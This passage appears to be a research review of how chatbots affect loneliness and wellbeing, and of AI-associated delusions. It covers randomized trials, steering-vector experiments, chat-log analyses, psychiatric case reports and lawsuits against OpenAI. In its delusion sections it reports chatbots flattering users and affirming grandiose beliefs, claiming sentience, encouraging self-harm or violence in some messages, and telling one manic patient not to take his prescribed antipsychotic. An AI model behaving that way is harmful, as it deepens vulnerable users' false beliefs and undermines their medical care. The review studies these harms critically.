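Suppose the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and 100 participants all start with a loneliness score of 2 out of 4. Ninety chat for five minutes a day and stay at 2. The other ten go through a break-up in the second week, start chatting for half an hour a day and finish at 3. The heaviest tenth of users are now a point lonelier than everyone else because of their break-ups. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't help, because everyone had the same score then. Real harm from heavy use could produce the same figures.

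On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether either change would have happened without it. Some of the 2,539 people recruited also didn't finish the study, and those who did may have got on better with the chatbot than those who dropped out.

### How few people use ChatGPT emotionally

Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, affection and pet names. They focused on heavy users of voice mode, defined as people who were among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day. Among about 6,000 of these users, most showed any given sign rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.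 Over time, emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, though it rose in a small group.

OpenAI surveyed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and a random sample of other voice users, and received 4,076 replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. People chose whether to answer the pop-up survey, so the replies may not represent either group well.

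Ordinary usage data can give a misleading picture of how voice and text differ. In an earlier set of 398,707 real conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, ChatGPT's messages showed more emotional signs in text. People who want an emotional conversation may prefer to speak, though the trial's voices also had different instructions from the standard one.

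Because heavy use is concentrated among a small share of users, trials that report averages can also miss its effects. If 2% of users became one standard deviation lonelier and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. No trial in this field is large enough to detect that.

### Models that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend people. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to behaviour such as joking, simulating emotion and claiming personal experiences. While the model wrote, they added some multiple of that direction:

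$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the direction and λ is the dose. At a dose of 1 the model was at its most relationship-seeking, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The method gives finer control than a written instruction, and users can't easily undo its effect through conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses, and 89% completed the study. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

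| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
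| Social health (loneliness and connectedness) | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The study was large enough for its null results on health to be informative. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so a warmer manner had almost no effect on the average person's emotional health over four weeks. Relationship-seeking models left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

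People also tired of the warmth. The relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A company that compares versions of its chatbot in single conversations would therefore overestimate how much regular users will enjoy the friendlier one. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a dose of about 0.5 and were lower at higher doses. GPT-4.1 rated the median model released in 2025 as behaving like one with a dose of 0.28.

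Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated that relationship-seeking models added one such person for every 23 people exposed to them. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one in 11.

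The comparison with addiction seems too strong for this evidence. The researchers sorted participants into four profiles by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen, so the 23% probably includes people whose ratings barely changed. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. Being sad to lose a daily conversation is also milder than dependence that disrupts someone's life. The random assignment does show that a friendlier manner caused more attachment.

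When the study ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. On average, people who used warm versions weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye than people who used cold ones, although goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions. People who used the coldest version were the most likely to feel worse afterwards.

Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation, at the start of the month. Compared with them, people who had emotional conversations ended up about the same, while people who talked about politics did somewhat better. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm. This comparison is weaker evidence because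 the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month of conversations or the single one.

### Companion and wellbeing apps

Talking to an AI companion seems to relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant. It worked about as well as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard. The experiments measured relief after single sessions and over a week.

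In a two-week trial, 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that the students who texted each other became about 9% less lonely.

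*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats, and that students who texted a fellow student had first met them briefly in person. That meeting makes it harder to tell how much effect the texting itself had. A fellow student can also become a friend, which is a real advantage of people over chatbots rather than a flaw in the comparison.

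In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days on either Replika, a companion app, or word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but their social health scores didn't change significantly more than other people's.

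With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Its results make a large effect of Replika, good or bad, unlikely but are compatible with a small one. The participants had also agreed to try an app for money, and someone who seeks out a companion may respond differently.

The clearest positive result comes from Flourish, an app designed to turn people's attention back to their own lives. It combines a chatbot called Sunnie with short exercises, such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to six weeks of access to Flourish or to a waiting list. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings (d = 0.33). They also gained a stronger sense of belonging, and their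 loneliness fell slightly faster than the other group's.

Flourish did not significantly reduce negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. The students weren't patients, so many may have had little depression to reduce. We can't infer from a trial of a wellbeing app whether chatbots built to treat mental illness, such as Therabot, reduce these symptoms.

Some of the benefit may have come from expecting to benefit, since the control students were on a waiting list and knew they were getting nothing. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the list of improvements suggests. The six main outcomes that improved relative to the control group over time all had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing a dozen outcomes. That correction is rather strict for outcomes that overlap as much as these do.

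Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. He led the earlier test of companion apps, in which Flourish was the only app that gave no manipulative replies when users said goodbye. Researchers without ties to the company led the recruitment and data collection, which helps, but an independent trial against another app would be more convincing.

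### Giving up chatbots for two weeks

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 AI services. The study took chatbots away from existing users because trials that add ten minutes of chatbot use to someone's day can't show what years of ordinary use have already changed. Most participants weren't using ChatGPT mainly for company, since 84% said they used it most often for productivity.

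The table shows how much more each outcome changed during the two weeks for people who gave up AI than for people who stopped for one day.

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
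| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The effect on loneliness is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who gave up AI would be less lonely than about 54% of the other group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. The gap in time spent socialising wasn't significant on average, but it widened over the two weeks.

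Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. If this explains the result, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier just by giving them fewer reasons to talk to others, even if they don't become attached to it. But only 8% of the written answers about social life mentioned turning to people for such help, and 42% reported little or no change.

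Longer abstinence may also have affected people's answers. Participants knew they had given up AI, and those who expected this to make them more sociable might have noticed or reported more contact. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the bonus for complying was $5.71 for one day and $80 for two weeks. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after giving more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, but this corrects only for differences they had measured.

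The effect on daily life could be larger or smaller than the estimate. Of those who finished the two weeks, 19% had used AI at some point, which would weaken the measured effect. The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and chance often exaggerates significant effects that are much smaller than a study was designed to detect. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out many of the most dependent users. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who used it for more time each day did not.

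Trials in which people quit social media are the closest comparison. Zhao and colleagues borrowed their design from trials led by Hunt Allcott and cited his work as evidence that leaving social media can increase offline activity and improve wellbeing. Giving up chatbots also increased contact with other people, but it didn't significantly improve mood or general wellbeing.

This doesn't mean that chatbots are better for mood than feeds. At the follow-up, giving up AI had improved emotional state by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.22, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Giving up AI also differs from giving up a feed, because someone who leaves ChatGPT mostly loses help with tasks, while someone who leaves Facebook loses news of friends as well as arguments with strangers.

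### A year with AI companions

Few experiments could keep people on or off a chatbot for a year, so longer studies have to follow people who choose whether to use one. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with fictional characters and invented partners, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used companions intensively at the start tended to still do so at follow-up. Intensive users at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person and reported lower wellbeing.

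Zhang and colleagues propose that AI companions lower wellbeing by displacing human contact. Their data fit this account, but they measured companion use, human contact and later wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. A person whose friends moved away during the year might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to Character.AI. The links were also weak. People who used companions one standard deviation more intensively spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Once the researchers accounted for later use and initial wellbeing, use at the start had no direct link with wellbeing a year later.

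Of the 439 participants, 108 had stopped using Character.AI by the second survey, and those who had used it less intensively at the start were more likely to have stopped.

### Adolescents

In a nationally representative survey by Robb and Mann (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Among the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support during the previous year, and 4% did so daily. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered only companion products, while the trial's figures include any AI used for those purposes. Neither figure measures whether the use helped or harmed people.

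The trials above provide little evidence about anyone still at school. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab excluded users who reported being under 18 from both of their studies, according to their *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. Kirk and colleagues recruited adults, and Guingrich and Graziano's youngest participants were 18. The participants closest in age were university students, but they usually have more freedom than a 14-year-old to choose who they spend time with.

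The effects could be larger for adolescents, who are still learning to make friends and settle arguments and get no practice at either from a companion that never objects. A teenager who can't talk to their family might also gain more from a chatbot than an adult would. Studies of adults can't show which effect is stronger. Asking teenagers who already use chatbots to stop for two weeks, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, would raise fewer ethical problems than giving companions to teenagers who don't use them.

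### Seeing machine-made posts

People can also see a lot of AI-generated text and video without talking to a chatbot. None of the trials above measured how this affects mood, trust or fatigue, because all of them varied conversations with a chatbot or access to one. Participants who gave up AI assistants for two weeks could still see AI-generated posts in their feeds.

The experiments in which AI labels made headlines seem less accurate are only indirect evidence about trust. They show how people react to being told about AI, but someone scrolling through unlabelled posts may not notice that a machine made them. Distrust of a labelled headline might also be limited to that headline, or it might spread to everything in the feed after months of such posts.

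Researchers could measure the effect of exposure itself by using a browser extension to randomly vary the share of machine-made posts in people's feeds, then asking about their mood and trust over several weeks. They would need to keep the topics and tone the same, since a feed with more AI videos of cute animals might cheer people up simply because of the animals. They would also need a reliable way to identify machine-made posts, which is difficult because detectors do little better than guessing on some AI text.

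## Delusions and crises in long chatbot conversations

The trials on loneliness and mood would probably miss a severe harm that affects one user in several thousand. AI-associated delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that form or deepen in conversations with a chatbot, may be such a harm. News reports often call the problem "AI psychosis", but that term isn't a diagnosis, and psychosis usually also involves other symptoms, such as hallucinations or disorganised speech.

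### How agreement could strengthen a false belief

The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which a user voices an idea and the chatbot affirms it and adds detail. The user treats the reply as independent evidence, becomes more confident and returns with a stronger version of the idea, which the chatbot affirms again. Sycophancy, which training on human approval can produce, would sustain this loop.

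Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that they have found a flaw in modern physics. They also assume that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with them if they are right as if they are wrong. By Bayes' rule, each agreement doubles their odds:

$$\text{odds after five agreements} = \frac{0.20}{0.80} \times 2^5 = 8$$

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 89%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was right, its replies are no evidence, and the person should still put the probability at 20%. Even an honest chatbot's fifth agreement would add little to its first, because the same model is evaluating much the same idea.

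Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a similar loop with a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion at random in proportion to their confidence, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When it is impartial, it accurately reports one of them at random, but when it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make something up. The user assumes it is always impartial.

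Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, towards one answer or the other. To become 99% sure of the false answer, the user needs 12 more reports for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is below 1%, according to a standard formula for random walks. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, it happened in half of the simulated conversations, because users became certain of whichever answer they leaned towards early on. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies misled users significantly more often than an impartial one. A chatbot that made up evidence at random also misled users, but less often, so the agreement itself caused some of the false beliefs.

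Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. If 40% of the true facts support the false answer, a chatbot with two facts to choose from can find one that does 64% of the time ($1 - 0.6^2$). Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. Warned users soon noticed and discounted extreme sycophancy, but a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies still misled them more often than an impartial one.

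The simulation shows that the loop can work even on a person who reasons well, but it isn't a general proof and doesn't show that the loop explains real cases. The unwarned "ideal" user does the arithmetic perfectly but makes the same false assumption about the chatbot as the person with the physics theory. For warned users, the danger is small in absolute terms. Averaged over all levels of sycophancy, a perfect reasoner with accurate expectations about the chatbot becomes 99% sure of a false answer at most about 1% of the time. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

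The simulated users also learn only from the chatbot. A starting belief of 50% is high for an idea such as living in a false universe, and a lower one makes the simulated delusions rarer. But real people make reasoning mistakes and may want the idea to be true.

### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Nine people had discussed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Another tried to found a church. One came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

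The researchers defined 28 features that a message could have and used a Gemini model to label every message.

| Feature | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Any marker of sycophancy | Over 80% of chatbot messages |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Sums up what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
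| Shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The first figure is over 70% in a chart in the same paper that averages across participants. It is less worrying than it looks, because good listeners also sum up what people tell them. In over a third of their messages, the chatbots told users that their ideas had historic or cosmic importance, which is more worrying.

After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how far into the conversation each message came, but they couldn't tell whether these messages kept people talking. Someone already absorbed in a relationship with a chatbot would probably both write more romantic messages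 and stay longer.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in another 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of them. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% and 17%.

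Moore and colleagues found their participants through a support group, publicity and word of mouth, and excluded logs that showed no signs of delusions. The study therefore can't show how common signs of delusions are in chatbot conversations. It also has no comparison group of people who chatted as long without coming to harm, and whose chatbots may have flattered them just as much.

The automatic labels are only moderately reliable. The researchers checked 560 of them by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

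$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the labels agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The software matched the researchers' majority view 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa among the researchers was only slightly higher, at 0.613. On whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the software's kappa was 0.08. The software flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers confirmed 82 of them. They checked all the flagged messages about suicide and violence by hand, so those counts are more trustworthy than the percentages in the table.

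### Psychiatric records and case reports

Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark, which avoided relying on people who came forward. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that they looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings in notes from September 2022 to June 2025. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients, including worse delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury in six and worse eating disorders in five. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or relieving loneliness.

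Doctors in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search must have missed many users, both harmed and unharmed. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Notes about possible harm became more common over time, but he thinks part of the increase came from growing awareness among staff. The researchers also say the study doesn't show a direct causal link, since the patients might have got worse anyway.

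The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who had taken a large dose of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept for about five hours over six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one reply included "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next."

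GPT-4o also gave him sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it played down the possibility of mania even after he went to hospital, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused it at first, citing a chatbot's advice, but accepted it after admission. His care plan banned ChatGPT, and he recovered over the following weeks. He was also receiving treatment and had stopped taking drugs, so his recovery doesn't show that the ban helped. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness.

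Other cases are just as hard to interpret. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old already in treatment for psychosis. He improved little in six weeks and began spending most evenings with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she also arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and total insomnia, which raised the possibility of a physical illness.

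Chatbots can also harm people without repeatedly agreeing with them. Shah and Morrin cite an earlier case in which a patient became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion.

### OpenAI's estimates and the missing comparison

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin calculate to be 560,000 people. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people on the same user count.

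These estimates come from automated searches for something rare, so even a tiny error rate can distort them greatly. Suppose 500 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software detects 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags 250 of the other 999,500, it will report 700 people, or 0.07%, and more than a third of them will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and that its estimates may change materially.

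Even perfect detection wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and many of them now use ChatGPT. If all 700 people in the example were really ill, and 690 would have been ill without ChatGPT, it would have caused ten cases. If only 400 would have been ill without it, it would have caused 300. OpenAI's estimate would be 0.07% either way. The estimate could also include people ChatGPT helped, such as someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts and then phoned a crisis line.

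None of the studies above shows how often similar people become ill without chatbots, so researchers can't use them to calculate a rate of harm. The chat logs come from people selected because they had been harmed. The Danish study's 38 patients out of 54,000 also come to 0.07%, but the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence. Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used chatbots, or how many of the 38 would have got worse anyway.

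### Cause, aggravation or coincidence

Some of the best-known cases suggest that chatbots can trigger delusions in healthy people. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, within weeks of talking to a chatbot, that he was trapped in a false universe. But he also took ketamine, and increased his intake on the chatbot's advice, so the chatbot wasn't the only possible cause.

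Østergaard is mainly concerned that chatbots worsen an illness someone already has or is developing, because they tend to validate users' beliefs. He advises caution for people with severe conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. The 19-year-old's case fits this view, but he may have turned to the chatbot because his treatment wasn't working.

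A sceptic could reply that people would have had these delusions anyway, and that chatbots only appear in their content. Psychiatrists have known for over a century that people build new technology into their delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a classic 1919 work on patients who believed in an "influencing machine" with parts such as invisible wires. Mania can also make people sleep little and talk a lot, so sending thousands of messages to a chatbot may be a symptom rather than a cause.

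Coincidence doesn't easily explain everything in Shah and Morrin's case. Even if the drugs caused the man's illness, he gave a chatbot's advice as a reason for refusing treatment. People with mania often refuse medication without such advice, but advice from a trusted source that contradicts a patient's doctors could plausibly delay recovery. It also seems easier to believe that a chatbot can worsen an illness than that it can cause one alone, because each of the individual medical cases above involved another possible contributor, such as drugs, fever or existing psychosis. Still, the review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

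Complete chat logs could show whether a delusion appeared before or after heavy use began, and whether the user or the chatbot first suggested it. A company introducing a new safeguard could also give it to a randomly chosen half of users a few weeks before the rest, and see whether signs of delusion became less common among those who had it. This experiment would measure the safeguard's effect without making anyone's chatbot more dangerous.

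### Tests of newer models

OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. It used automatic grading to test the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type, and asked clinicians to compare the updated model's replies with GPT-4o's.

| Type of conversation | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard: earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) |
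|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automatic grades probably exaggerate the improvement. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so older models would naturally score badly on them. The clinicians' judgments are more convincing, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also wrote the standard for good replies and published the results itself.

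*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users drift towards delusions or crises over days or weeks, so tests should follow whole conversations rather than single replies. OpenAI has tested long conversations about self-harm and suicide, and reports that its then-latest models remained over 95% reliable. Some participants in Moore and colleagues' study had used GPT-5, which also showed sycophancy, but there was too little data to tell whether it was better or worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released newer models, so none of these results shows how its current ones behave.

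### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of presenting harmful products as safe. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

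Private plaintiffs make similar claims. One, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. California's courts have combined many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding.

OpenAI replied to the states that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. All of the alleged incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a more protective version of ChatGPT for teenagers, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and in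 October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of the teen version's protections don't work as intended.

The states have not yet proved their allegations. They mainly claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety, so a court could rule for them without determining how often ChatGPT causes or worsens delusions. The company's records could still help researchers if they become public, particularly any internal tests of how its models behave in long conversations.
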